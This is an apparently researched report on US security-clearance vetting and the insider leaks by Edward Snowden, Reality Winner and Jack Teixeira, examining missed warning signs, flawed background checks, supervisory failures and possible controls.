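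Snowden first applied for a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a security job at a University of Maryland language research center. The only negative information investigators found was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access. He saw a counselor, who recommended him without reservation for a position of trust, and he passed a polygraph. After four months at the reception desk, he moved to a contractor working for the CIA. The agency hired him as an employee in August 2006, when he was 23.

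The CIA trained Snowden to run communications systems at its overseas stations. Within three months he was complaining about morale, pay and how the agency assigned people abroad. When his supervisors' responses didn't satisfy him, he surveyed his classmates and emailed one of the ten most senior executives in the agency. He then told the CIA's inspector general that his managers were treating him unfairly, but withdrew the complaint a day later.

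In March 2007 Snowden went to Geneva. A supervisor there called him energetic but wrote that he did not recognize the chain of command and often took advice badly. Managers held six counseling sessions with him between October 2007 and April 2008. In September 2008 he asked to leave early. The CIA refused, and he flew home anyway for medical appointments for himself and his fiancée. His supervisors recommended that he not return to Geneva.

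While still a CIA employee, Snowden applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later in 2009. The NSA approved him that April, and he went to work at an NSA site in Japan. He moved to NSA Hawaii in 2012, still with Dell, and joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in March 2013. Booz Allen hired him despite noticing discrepancies in his résumé, according to Reuters reporting in Government Executive's *Snowden's Resumé Raised Questions, but Booz Allen Hired Him Anyway* (2013). He flew to Hong Kong in May, and the first story based on his leaks appeared on June 5.

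### The CIA's warning

In October 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had suspected Snowden of trying to break into classified files, and that a supervisor had written a critical note about him. Apparently neither the suspicion nor the note reached the NSA, according to officials from that story quoted by UPI (2013). One said the note "slipped through the cracks". The CIA then denied that it had filed a report of a suspected break-in or sent Snowden home over one, according to its statement in Techdirt's *CIA Warned About Snowden Trying To Get Into Computers He Wasn't Authorized* (2013). The denial did not rule out a milder complaint about his behavior.

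The CIA passed on its concern about Snowden, but too late for the NSA's decision. The CIA's security office updated his entry in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of clearance holders, after he resigned on April 16, 2009, according to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019) on the Electrospaces weblog. The government has blacked out what the office added. The NSA had checked the database on March 31, when his record was clean, and the system did not alert it to the change.

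In September 2010 Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computers, but the CIA refused him access because of the entry, the House Intelligence Committee found. Dell put him on leave for three months, until a position opened that needed no clearance. Snowden wrote in his memoir that someone had persuaded him to move into sales because it paid better.

An earlier warning might not have changed the NSA's decision. The committee thought it unclear whether the agency would have treated him any differently.

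### The 2011 reinvestigation

Snowden was due for a routine reinvestigation in the fall of 2010. U.S. Investigations Services (USIS) carried it out under contract to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversaw most federal background investigations at the time. USIS finished in May 2011 and reported nothing against him.

After the leaks Frank Montoya, who headed the government's counterintelligence office, reviewed the file. He concluded that USIS "did not present a comprehensive picture", according to Government Executive's *Snowden's Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). The House committee's account and ClearanceJobs' *Snowden's Background Check Found Lacking* (2013) fill in the details:

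- **Employment.** USIS did not verify that Snowden had worked for the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. He had told the company that the job was classified and that he could give no references for it, according to Business Insider.
- **A security violation.** Snowden himself reported a past violation. USIS did not check his version of it.
- **Foreign travel.** He had made a trip to India without reporting it, and the investigators did not pursue it.
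- **Interviews.** USIS found no character references beyond the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

The most serious failure was not contacting the CIA. An investigator who reached its security office in early 2011 could have learned that the agency had refused Snowden access a few months earlier.

### The cases USIS sent in unfinished

The government also accused USIS of a much larger fraud. The company's contracts required it to review the quality of each investigation before sending the case to OPM. OPM paid 90 percent of the fee when the case arrived, so any wait for review delayed the company's income.

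Blake Percival, USIS's director of fieldwork services, said managers told him to send in cases without the review, a practice known inside the company as "dumping" or "flushing". He refused, and USIS fired him in June 2011. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department alleged that USIS dumped at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 percent of its investigations in that period, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014).

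In April 2011, OPM wrote to USIS that four employees had released 13,113 reports in one week. USIS blamed a gap in OPM's systems. The government later alleged that USIS staff on a second OPM contract helped the company avoid dumping the types of cases that OPM was likely to check.

USIS and its parent company, Altegrity, filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. To settle the case, they gave up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. No court decided whether they were liable, and the Justice Department described the claims against them as "allegations only".

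Snowden's reinvestigation fell within the period of the alleged dumping, but the settlement announcement did not mention him. The Justice Department's main complaint against USIS was that nobody had reviewed the finished work, whereas Montoya found fault with the work itself. A reviewer might have sent back a file with an unverified employer and two friendly references, so a skipped review could have let those flaws through, though there is no public evidence that it did.

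### What a flawless investigation could have found

The guidelines in force in 2011 were an earlier version of the current ones, with the same 13 headings. The House committee did not say which guideline any of Snowden's conduct fell under, so the matches below are interpretations.

| Known or knowable by May 2011 | Guideline | Grounds for denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes with CIA managers, six counseling sessions, flying home against orders | E, personal conduct | Possibly, as a pattern of breaking rules |
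| The CIA's database entry and its refusal of access in 2010 | Unknown, because the reason is secret | Perhaps the strongest, since an agency had already acted on it |
| A past security violation | K, handling protected information | Depends on how serious it was; he reported it himself |
| Altering how the CIA's performance review software displayed his review | M, use of information technology | Yes if he had no permission, which is in dispute |
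| An unreported trip to India | E if he hid it; B, foreign influence, if he had contacts there | Weak without evidence of either |
| Trying to get information on the Iraq war that his job did not require | K | Weak; he failed, and the evidence is a co-worker's memory |
| Public forum posts about life in Switzerland while under diplomatic cover | E | Weak; poor judgment, but no known disclosure of secrets |
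| A 2009 CIA report on his fitness for duty | I, psychological conditions | Not unless it found a condition that impaired his judgment |
| Telling a co-worker that government surveillance had gone too far | None | No; Guideline A does not cover criticism of policy |

Accounts of the software incident differ. In its summary, the committee accused Snowden of doctoring his performance evaluations. The full review said only that he manipulated the font. It added that the CIA recalled him for a talk with the head of its technical officers in Europe. Gellman wrote that Snowden had found a security hole and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission, without changing what the evaluation said. A good investigator would have asked the supervisor whether this was true.

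Most of the committee's other charges of dishonesty would not have helped an investigator in 2011. It accused Snowden of exaggerating the résumé he sent to the NSA and stealing the answers to an NSA employment test, both in 2012. The summary also claimed he had lied about earning a high school equivalency diploma. But Gellman had seen the state's record of the test, which Snowden passed in 2004, and a footnote in the full review acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen such records.

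An adjudicator with all of this would have had good reason to delay the renewal until the CIA explained itself, and could well have then denied it, because the rules resolve doubt against the applicant. But the CIA had kept Snowden away from its own information without getting his clearance revoked, and his known misconduct was more than two years old. A denial was a real possibility, though it is hard to say more without knowing what the CIA wrote.

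A denial on any grounds would have kept Snowden out of the Hawaii job where he copied the files. But the government might have stopped him for a fault that many harmless people share, as with Ana Montes's false degree. Snowden wrote in reply to the committee, "Was I pain in the ass to work with? Perhaps; many technologists are," according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016).

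### Sloppy vetting or a change of mind

Many officials concluded from these failures that careless vetting had let Snowden in. A Republican lawmaker told the *Times* that the system's weakness was that it let a person with a bad report keep his clearance and change jobs. Congress responded mainly by making personnel security more rigorous, as the Federation of American Scientists noted about the House committee's next intelligence bill.

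The law professor Mike Dorf, in *How Effective Are Background Checks?* (2013), thought that even perfect vetting would miss some leakers. Investigators often called him about former students and asked whether they gambled, drank, took drugs or held prejudices. In 21 years of teaching he had never had anything damaging to report. He suspected that applicants themselves supplied the names of people like him, as Snowden did with his mother and girlfriend. But his main objection was that a "squeaky clean patriot" could receive a clearance, see what he takes to be government wrongdoing, and then decide to expose it. At the time of the investigation, that person has no plan to leak and no reason to form one.

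Snowden's own account partly fits this. He wrote in his memoir that the idea of NSA mass surveillance did not become "thinkable" to him until some time after he moved to Japan in 2009. If so, nobody could have discovered his objection when he got his first clearance in 2005 or joined the CIA in 2006.

The argument is weaker for the 2011 reinvestigation, because by then he had spent more than a year at NSA sites. A co-worker from his first NSA posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. An investigator who interviewed colleagues might have heard about this, but it would have been as weak a sign as Montes's views on Nicaragua. Other colleagues would have given a different impression. One in Hawaii heard him defend Manning but recalled that he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

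Snowden and the committee disagree about what prompted his disclosures. He has said his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress misleading testimony about NSA surveillance. The committee found that he had begun mass downloads eight months earlier, on July 12, 2012. He also tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and contacted the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. Clapper's testimony may have settled his decision to disclose the files, but it cannot have led him to start copying them.

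The committee chose to emphasize a quarrel at work. In June 2012 a software patch that Snowden had installed crashed servers at several NSA sites. A manager sent a sarcastic group email, and Snowden replied to everyone, copying in an official several levels higher. After a sharp reprimand he apologized, and the manager accepted. The downloads began 17 days after the apology. The timing suggests that the quarrel may have played a part, but it is weak evidence that he risked prison over it.

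Whether Snowden acted mainly out of resentment or conscience, the trigger came after USIS had finished its work. His CIA file could have given some warning of resentment, because it contained several similar quarrels and a reader might have expected more of them. It held much less that could have predicted an act of conscience.

The two sides also disagree about whether he gave any warning. Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns about surveillance programs to more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence that he had. If he did, the NSA missed a much better warning than anything in his background; otherwise, he kept his objections from the people who could have acted on them.

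Dorf's argument has a gap. Huge numbers of cleared people see troubling material and never leak it, and Dorf himself wondered why such leaks are not more common. Access alone therefore can't explain Snowden's leak. Something about the person must matter too, but the usual questions about debts and drinking are a poor way to find it. The House committee seems to have partly accepted this, because it directed the intelligence director to review whether investigators should collect different information to detect leakers than to detect traditional threats.

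It is hard to think what that information would be. Snowden's habit of going over his managers' heads looks like a warning in hindsight, but he took his complaint to the inspector general, one of the places the government wants unhappy employees to go. An agency that denied clearances for this would discourage other employees from raising objections.

### The copying

Snowden did not need advanced skills to take the files. He used two download programs that the NSA kept on its networks for systems administrators, searched colleagues' personal drives, and asked several co-workers for their login credentials. His job involved moving large amounts of data, so the volume did not set off alerts. A fellow administrator asked why Snowden's drive was so full, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

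The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple controls would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have detected misuse of the download programs, disabled removable storage for employees who did not need it, and required two people for every transfer to a portable device. Detection would have been the least certain, because Snowden had a legitimate reason to move files in bulk. Requiring a second person would have made it much harder to take the files out of the building. The NSA planned such controls only after the leaks and had not finished introducing them by August 2016.

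## Reality Winner: one document and an ordinary record

Reality Winner went to prison for leaking a single report, whereas Manning and Snowden took files in bulk. She was a linguist for an NSA contractor in Augusta, Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a Top Secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. She confessed to the FBI 25 days after printing it. An investigator would have found less to worry about in her history than in Snowden's, and much of what prosecutors later used to portray her as dangerous came from her phone and notebooks.

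### From the Air Force to prison

Winner grew up in south Texas and entered the Air Force in December 2010, a few months after finishing high school. She became a linguist in Farsi, Dari and Pashto and held a TS/SCI clearance. Her mother testified that Winner never got into trouble in the service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Transcript of Arraignment and Detention Hearing* (2017). Winner left the Air Force in late 2016 with an honorable discharge and a commendation.

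Winner's access to classified material ended on November 15, 2016, but she regained it within three months. Pluribus International, a contractor, hired her in February 2017 and assigned her to the NSA. She signed a promise to protect secrets "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion".

On May 9 Winner searched the NSA's classified system and found a four-day-old report on a Russian military cyberattack against US voting systems. The report had nothing to do with her job. She printed it, folded it in half and hid it in her pantyhose. "Nobody pats you down," she told the FBI, according to Townhall's *Reality Winner Tells FBI How She Smuggled Documents Out of NSA*. She mailed it from Augusta within about two days. She told agents she was angry about things she had seen in the media and wanted to correct them. She said she couldn't understand why nobody had leaked the report already.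 She also said she was frustrated with her job, WABE reported.

Prosecutors charged her with one count under the Espionage Act. She pleaded not guilty, then agreed to a plea deal in June 2018. That August a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. The local US attorney called this the longest sentence yet for leaking national defense information to the media. That can be true only of civilian courts, because a military judge had given Manning 35 years.

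### How investigators found her

The NSA learned of the leak on May 30, when The Intercept sent it a copy of the report and asked about it for an upcoming story. Justin Garrick, the FBI agent on the case, described in *Criminal Complaint* (2017) how the NSA narrowed the search. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. According to the NSA's records, six people had printed the report. The agency checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had had email contact with The Intercept.

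The emails had no apparent connection to the leak. In late March she had written from a personal account to ask for podcast transcripts, and the site had confirmed her subscription, according to *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017). The reporter supplied another clue around May 24, when he sent photographs of the report to a government contractor he knew, asked whether it was genuine, and mentioned that it had come with an Augusta postmark. The contractor thought the report was fake but told the NSA about the exchange on June 1.

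That September, Garrick testified in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia (2017) that only two of the six, including Winner, had printed both the report and its attachment. The Intercept had both documents.

Agents searched her home on June 3, and she admitted the leak after first denying it. The Intercept published its story two days later. It had received the document anonymously and did not know who had sent it, according to its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017). The pages and the postmark helped investigators find Winner.

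### What anyone could have seen beforehand

The guidelines that applied to Snowden were still in force when the NSA hired Winner. The matches in the last column are again interpretations.

| Evidence | Who could have seen it before the leak | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Six years in the Air Force, honorable discharge, no criminal record | Any investigator | In her favor |
| Public posts attacking President Trump | Anyone | No concern |
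| Putting a thumb drive into a Top Secret computer in November 2016 | Staff who could read the system's logs | K and M; serious |
| Printing a Top Secret report unrelated to her work just afterward | The same staff | K; serious |
| Counseling for mishandling classified information in February 2017 | Her employer and the NSA | K; depends on what she did |
| Private messages about America, Snowden and the polygraph | Her sister | Mostly no concern; A is arguable |
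| A screenshot on how to contact news outlets anonymously | Nobody, without her consent or a warrant | No clear match, but a reason to question her |
| Notebooks at home | Nobody, without her consent or a warrant | K for the classified details in them; little else |

An investigator could have read Winner's public posts. A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence allows that, but bars investigators from asking applicants for their passwords. The FBI needed a warrant to read her messages and notebooks without her cooperation, and it had grounds for one only after the leak. She wrote the messages after she had started work, so they could not have affected the decision to hire her.

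Winner's use of a thumb drive was the best warning. Six days before she lost her Air Force access, she searched online to see whether Top Secret computers detect flash drives, then put one into such a computer for about two minutes. The government never recovered the drive or established whether she had copied anything. She told the FBI she had wanted to know how other people got personal photos onto their computers. Whatever her reason, an adjudicator could have refused her a clearance over the incident. It was also much more relevant than Montes's false claim to have a degree, because it concerned how she treated classified systems. But there is no public sign that anyone raised it when the NSA took her on.

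The counseling is harder to judge because Garrick did not describe what Winner had done. He testified that she signed a counseling statement on February 15, less than a week after joining Pluribus, for mishandling classified information. A minor mistake by a new employee would normally justify the reminder of the rules that she received.

Some of the private evidence looks weaker in context. Prosecutors repeatedly quoted Winner telling her sister that she hated America, but in the same exchange she wrote "I'm no radical" and said her complaint was mostly about Americans' obsession with air conditioning. In a notebook she wrote "I want to burn the White House down", followed by a line about moving to Kurdistan or Nepal and the words "Ha ha". The prosecutor presented this as alarming in June but conceded in September that it might have been a joke.

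The NSA had also given Winner conditional access before she took the required polygraph, and she still had not taken it when she printed the report. She joked to her sister that she would fail the question about plotting against the government. She might well have passed, as Ames and Montes did while they were spying. But if the NSA had withheld access until she took the test, the delay alone might have kept her from having access in May.

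### Whether she took the job in order to leak

If Winner already planned to leak when she applied, she resembled Shriver, and there was a plan for an entry check to detect. If she decided later, she was closer to Dorf's disillusioned patriot.

Prosecutors had some good evidence that Winner had planned to leak. On February 1 she installed Tor, software that hides a person's internet activity. On February 7, two days before she joined Pluribus, she saved an image headed "If you see abuse, leak it", which listed eight news outlets and ways to reach them anonymously. On her first day there, she told her sister that it had been hard not to laugh when a security officer warned about people like Snowden. The district judge concluded that she had sought classified work "with the intent to anonymously share information with news outlets", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response in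 Opposition to Motion for Release* (2018).

Winner told Garrick that she took the job for a different reason, to regain her clearance and deploy to Afghanistan as a Pashto linguist, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Order* (2017). That would explain her searches for cleared jobs overseas and some of her interest in the Taliban. The report she leaked did not exist until May 5. When questioned by Winner's lawyer, Garrick agreed that using Tor was not by itself a sign of espionage.

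The judge was deciding whether to release her before trial, and her plea meant that no jury ever weighed the evidence. But the February 7 image is strong evidence. She had probably at least considered leaking before she started the job, without having any particular document in mind. An investigator could have learned this only from Winner or her phone.

### Political opinion as a screening criterion

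Millions of Americans, including many with clearances, hold strong political opinions, and almost none of them leak, so Winner's politics gave the NSA little reason to reject her.

About 4 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2016. Suppose that one in ten of them, or 400,000 people, disliked the president or American policy as strongly as Winner did. The Obama administration prosecuted eight people under the Espionage Act for sharing classified information with journalists, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Even if all eight had come from this group, they would have been one in 50,000 of its members. Prosecutors surely miss many leakers. Even if the true number were 100 times higher, an agency that rejected the whole group would turn away 499 harmless people for every leaker.

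Opinions also change while a clearance lasts. A person who is content with the government when cleared may be furious with it after the next election. If agencies screened for political anger, each new administration could use the process to remove its critics, and applicants would learn to hide their views.

Winner's general opinions, such as her dislike of capitalism and air conditioning, don't explain why she leaked a report about Russian hackers either.

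Her approval of leaking was more relevant. In March she called a large WikiLeaks release of secret material "awesome" and told her sister in a message that she was on the side of Snowden and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Guideline A covers sympathy with people who commit espionage, and prosecutors had charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, so an adjudicator who knew of the message could reasonably have asked her about it. Refusing clearance to everyone with such views would still have produced a great many false positives, because plenty of Americans admired Snowden and very few ever gave a secret to a reporter.

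### Finding a leaker and stopping a leak

The NSA identified Winner quickly because it kept records of who printed what, a basic form of user activity monitoring. But she printed the report on May 9, and the agency had no reason to look for her until The Intercept contacted it three weeks later. By the time agents came to her home, the site had the document and was about to publish it.

To prevent the leak, the NSA would have needed a control that worked before the report left the building. Winner's clearance gave her access to the report even though she had no need to know its contents. The most direct remedy would have been to limit her to material for her own assignment, so that she could not open the report, but analysts sometimes need to read outside their own subject. The NSA could also have required a second person to approve printing.

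Searching people at the exit would have been less reliable, because guards who checked only bags would have missed a page under her clothing. Winner had also taken out classified information without printing it. At her home, agents found a small piece of paper with handwritten details about foreign intelligence targets linked to terrorism, which she had obtained from government systems. Montes also took secrets home without printing them, by memorizing what she read.

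Quickly identifying the person responsible limits the damage by ending their access. Ames spied for almost nine years and Montes for more than 16, whereas Winner was at the NSA for less than four months. But early identification does much less against someone who wants to release only one document.

The risk of being identified may also deter other people, but only if they expect to be caught and care about the penalty. Winner seems to have expected some monitoring, since she looked up whether computers detect thumb drives and researched anonymous ways to send documents. Yet she printed the report on a system that recorded print jobs, and she had contacted The Intercept from a work computer. After her arrest she told her sister that "they were able to trace it back to me", which suggests she had hoped they couldn't. Snowden named himself within days of the first stories, so the risk of identification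 did not deter him.

Both sides of the argument over Winner's punishment assumed that it would deter others. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Bobby L. Christine Regarding Sentencing for Reality Winner* predicted that it would "give pause to others" with access to secrets. Jameel Jaffer, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Warns Reality Winner's Harsh Sentence Will Chill Whistleblowers*, feared the same effect because he thought the public would lose information it needed. They may be right, but eight prosecutions under Obama and Manning's 35-year sentence had not deterred Winner, though nobody knows how many other people they did deter.

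## Jack Teixeira: a known record and violations his supervisors saw

Between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, Jack Teixeira's colleagues in the Massachusetts Air National Guard noticed him taking an improper interest in intelligence four times. He kept his access each time and continued sharing secrets with an online chat group until shortly before the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. Before he received his clearance, local police had refused him a firearms card over threats he made at school, which made his earlier record more troubling than Reality Winner's.

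Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and served at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, where he maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other members of the 102nd Intelligence Wing used. He was not an intelligence analyst, but his job required a TS/SCI clearance, which he received in 2021.

### What officials could have known in 2021

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and make racial threats. He said he had been discussing a video game, but other students disagreed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). That year the local police denied him a firearms identification card because of the remarks. He applied again in 2019 and 2020. In the 2020 application, he argued that the police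 could trust him with a gun because he held a position of trust in the government. He eventually got a permit, according to NCJA's *Alleged guardsman leaker made violent threats yet got gun permit*, a news digest from an association of criminal justice agencies.

Teixeira may not have had to report his school suspension or the denial of his gun card application on the clearance questionnaire, because neither was an arrest or a charge. But an investigator who searched the local police files could have found both.

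The Air Force Inspector General concluded that the clearance process had identified potential security concerns about Teixeira, but that nobody passed the results of the field investigation to his unit. The investigator had most likely learned of the school incident, since little else in Teixeira's known history before 2021 would have raised concerns.

The adjudicator's reasoning is not public. The threats fit best under Guidelines J (criminal conduct) and E (personal conduct). In Teixeira's favor, he had been 16 at the time, the incident was three years old, and he had since joined the military. But the police had considered the remarks serious enough to refuse him a gun card, and his explanation was disputed. An adjudicator could reasonably have decided either way.

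The Wall Street Journal, as NCJA noted, reported that clearing Teixeira so soon after the police refused to let him have a gun suggested lapses in the process. That argument is weakened because the police, who knew the school incident well, later decided he could have one. But if his claim to a position of trust helped persuade them, they were relying on a military that had not finished vetting him.

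In July 2021 Teixeira signed several agreements about secrecy and computer use. In one he promised not to open or research any record that his job did not require. In another he consented to monitoring and initialed a warning that technical safeguards "provide little security" unless every user takes responsibility. He began breaking these promises about six months later.

### What he took and shared

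From around January 2022, Teixeira posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He typed out some of it and posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all with visible classification markings. Much of the material concerned the war in Ukraine. Other users passed it on, and news outlets began reporting the leak around April 6, 2023.

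Teixeira found the material on a network that the intelligence agencies share. One agency could audit his activity there, and its results, which went back to February 26, 2022, showed that he had run hundreds of searches and opened hundreds of classified documents, none of which he needed to repair computers. Around July 30, 2022, he also searched for several mass shootings and for Ruby Ridge, a deadly 1992 standoff between federal agents and a family in Idaho.

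An FBI agent watched an expert run the audit on April 17, 2023, four days after Teixeira's arrest. The government had been recording his misconduct for more than a year, but there is no sign that anyone examined those records in time to stop him.

### What his colleagues saw

The Secretary of the Air Force ordered an investigation of the wing, separate from the criminal case, as the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* explains. The Inspector General's findings, together with memos by Teixeira's superiors that prosecutors filed in court, give this sequence:

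| Date | What colleagues saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told a supervisor; nobody wrote it down |
| September 15, 2022 | Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence | Told him to stop and wrote a memo; nobody checked what the note said or whether he had shredded it |
| October 25, 2022 | Teixeira asking very specific questions at an intelligence briefing, despite the earlier warning | Told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and wrote a memo |
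| January 30, 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence unrelated to his job | Wrote a memo and notified security officials, but did not tell them everything about the earlier incidents |

Not everyone in the unit knew the whole sequence, but the Inspector General found that three people who understood their duty to report Teixeira to security officials deliberately did not. Members of the unit feared that those officials might "overreact".

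That fear is easier to understand from the unit's perspective, because a full report could have cost a young airman his clearance and his job, and what his colleagues had seen looked more like curiosity than betrayal. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing anything.

The unit's leaders had also blurred the need-to-know rule by encouraging computer technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General criticized this because it gave technicians more classified information than they needed and made colleagues less sure when to challenge someone's interest in it. In October, for instance, a superior had to judge whether a technician at a briefing was asking too many questions, which is much harder than judging whether he should have been there at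 all.

The night shift gave Teixeira further opportunities. People on that shift sometimes worked alone for hours, and the unit did not monitor what they printed. A rule requiring a second person to approve printing, which might also have stopped Winner, would have been hard to enforce with so few people on duty. But someone could have reviewed a log of print jobs the next morning.

One colleague told the FBI that Teixeira was quiet but often talked about guns, and that if Teixeira ever shot anyone at work, the colleague expected to be the first. Such a fear is a good reason to speak to a supervisor, whether or not it suggests that someone will disclose secrets.

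### What an earlier report could have prevented

The Inspector General judged that a full report would probably have led security officials to restrict Teixeira's access. Restricting it would have reduced "the length and depth" of the disclosures by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

By the summer of 2022, when someone is first known to have noticed a violation, Teixeira had already been posting classified information for about six months, so acting then would not have prevented the leak altogether. Suspending his access in September would still have stopped much of the most harmful activity. A member of the chat group told the FBI that Teixeira began photographing documents at home around January 2023 because he was afraid someone would catch him copying text at work.

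The warnings may therefore have made the leak worse. They came in September and October and gave Teixeira good reason to think people were watching him take notes, but he could still open and print documents. Photographs of whole documents with their markings were also more convincing to strangers than text typed by an anonymous gamer.

### Punishment

In December 2023 the Air Force announced that it had disciplined 15 people, ranked from sergeant to colonel. Some lost their posts and others received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who commanded its intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy. The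 Air Force also reassigned the group's mission to other organizations, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

The Air Force's treatment of the group may have taught commanders in other units that ignoring violations can end a career. But they also saw the whole group lose its mission once its failures became known, which could make a nervous supervisor even less willing to tell outsiders about a problem.

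Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information. That November, Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. The prison term was nearly three times Winner's. Military charges were still pending then, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). A court-martial in March 2025 gave him a dishonorable discharge but no more prison time.

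### Investigation, adjudication or supervision

The system could have failed with Teixeira in three ways. The investigation could have missed important facts, the adjudicator could have accepted a risk that the investigation had found, or his unit could have failed to act on what it saw afterward. More interviews would help with the first failure, stricter standards with the second, and better reporting or tighter controls with the third.

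The evidence that Teixeira's background investigation failed is weak. His history was in local police files, and the Inspector General's finding about potential security concerns suggests that investigators had found at least part of it. He had not yet leaked anything, so they had no disclosure to find. By contrast, the contractor that conducted Edward Snowden's reinvestigation never spoke to his supervisors at the CIA.

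The adjudicator more likely knew about the school incident and cleared Teixeira anyway. In hindsight that was a mistake, but a threat made at 16 was poor evidence that he would leak documents, the crime for which he went to prison. The threat suggested that he might become violent, and some of his later messages made that danger look more serious. In November 2022 he wrote that he would like to kill a great many people, and in February 2023 he asked what kind of rifle would suit shooting from a parked SUV.

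The evidence is strongest by far for the third failure. Teixeira's superiors saw him break rules about classified information, told him to stop, saw him apparently ignore the warning, and wrote some of this down. Guideline K covers viewing protected information beyond one's need to know and continuing lax security practices after a manager's warning. By late October 2022, security officials would have had grounds to suspend his access and review his clearance, even without knowing about Discord or what he had said at school.

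Defenders of the clearance process can fairly say that it worked as designed. Adjudicators were never meant to predict the next several years of a 19-year-old's life. They weighed an old incident and cleared Teixeira under rules that allowed for his age, and his colleagues were then required to report any violations. His colleagues saw violations but didn't report them fully. If the three people who understood their duty had carried it out, the government would have removed a bad risk using recent and relevant evidence.

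This defense is largely right about where the failure occurred, but local supervision is part of the clearance system, which relies on colleagues to report one another. Teixeira's colleagues did not trust security officials to respond sensibly. Chelsea Manning's supervisors kept quiet for a different reason, a shortage of analysts, but they also decided that reporting would do more harm than good. Because the clearance system depends on such reports, it has to give people some reason to make them.

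Teixeira's unit was also not told about the concerns in his background investigation, and the Inspector General thought it might have acted sooner if it had known. A supervisor who knew that the police had once refused Teixeira a gun card might have taken a colleague's fear of him more seriously. One reason to keep such information from a unit is that supervisors could treat a recruit as a suspect for years over something he said at school. A compromise would be to tell only the unit's security officer, who could then compare the information with any later violations, but in Teixeira's case this would have worked only if someone had told the officer about the violations.

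### Showing off as a motive

Attorney General Merrick Garland said that Teixeira had leaked "to impress anonymous friends on the internet". Garland's department had prosecuted Teixeira, but the chat records largely support Garland's account. Teixeira was an administrator of the server where he posted, and he sent more than 40,000 messages on Discord in about five months. He encouraged members to request information. In March 2023 he thanked his audience and said he had enjoyed sharing "something that not many people get to see". He then announced that he would stop the updates, but offered to send members private summaries of events in their own countries.

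His lawyers gave a kinder explanation, that he wanted his friends to understand the war in Ukraine and not be misled by false information. The two explanations could both be true, since someone can enjoy informing his friends and also enjoy being the only one able to do it. Money does not seem to have been a motive. Prosecutors did not allege that anyone had paid Teixeira, and he was worth about $19,000 when the FBI arrested him, roughly half of it in guns.

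The threat of prison did not deter Teixeira, apparently because he thought nobody could find him. When a member of the group asked in November 2022 whether the material was classified, he indicated that it was, like everything he had told them before. He added that he had "plausible deniability" and that no one in the group knew where he worked or how to identify him. But he had given Discord his real name and home address for billing. In April 2023 he told another user to delete his messages and say nothing. Agents later found a smashed tablet, laptop and Xbox in a dumpster at his home.

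None of the 13 guidelines mentions a wish to impress people. Guideline I, on psychological conditions, and Guideline L, on outside activities, would hardly cover showing off to other gamers. Guideline K applied once Teixeira had posted a secret, whatever his reasons, but before that an adjudicator had no guideline for considering this motive.

It would be hard to write a screening question about the desire to impress friends, because most people enjoy impressing their friends and the question would mainly favor applicants who denied it. An investigator who asked Teixeira in 2021 about his online life might have learned that he liked guns, video games and military news, as do many other young men who enlist.

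## What 83 convicted insiders had done before arrest

Colleagues saw warning signs in Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira, but a few famous cases can't show how common such signs are among offenders. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) looked for them in the histories of 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department, to find points at which the department could have stepped in. The researchers did the work for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon founded after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for some 20 years.

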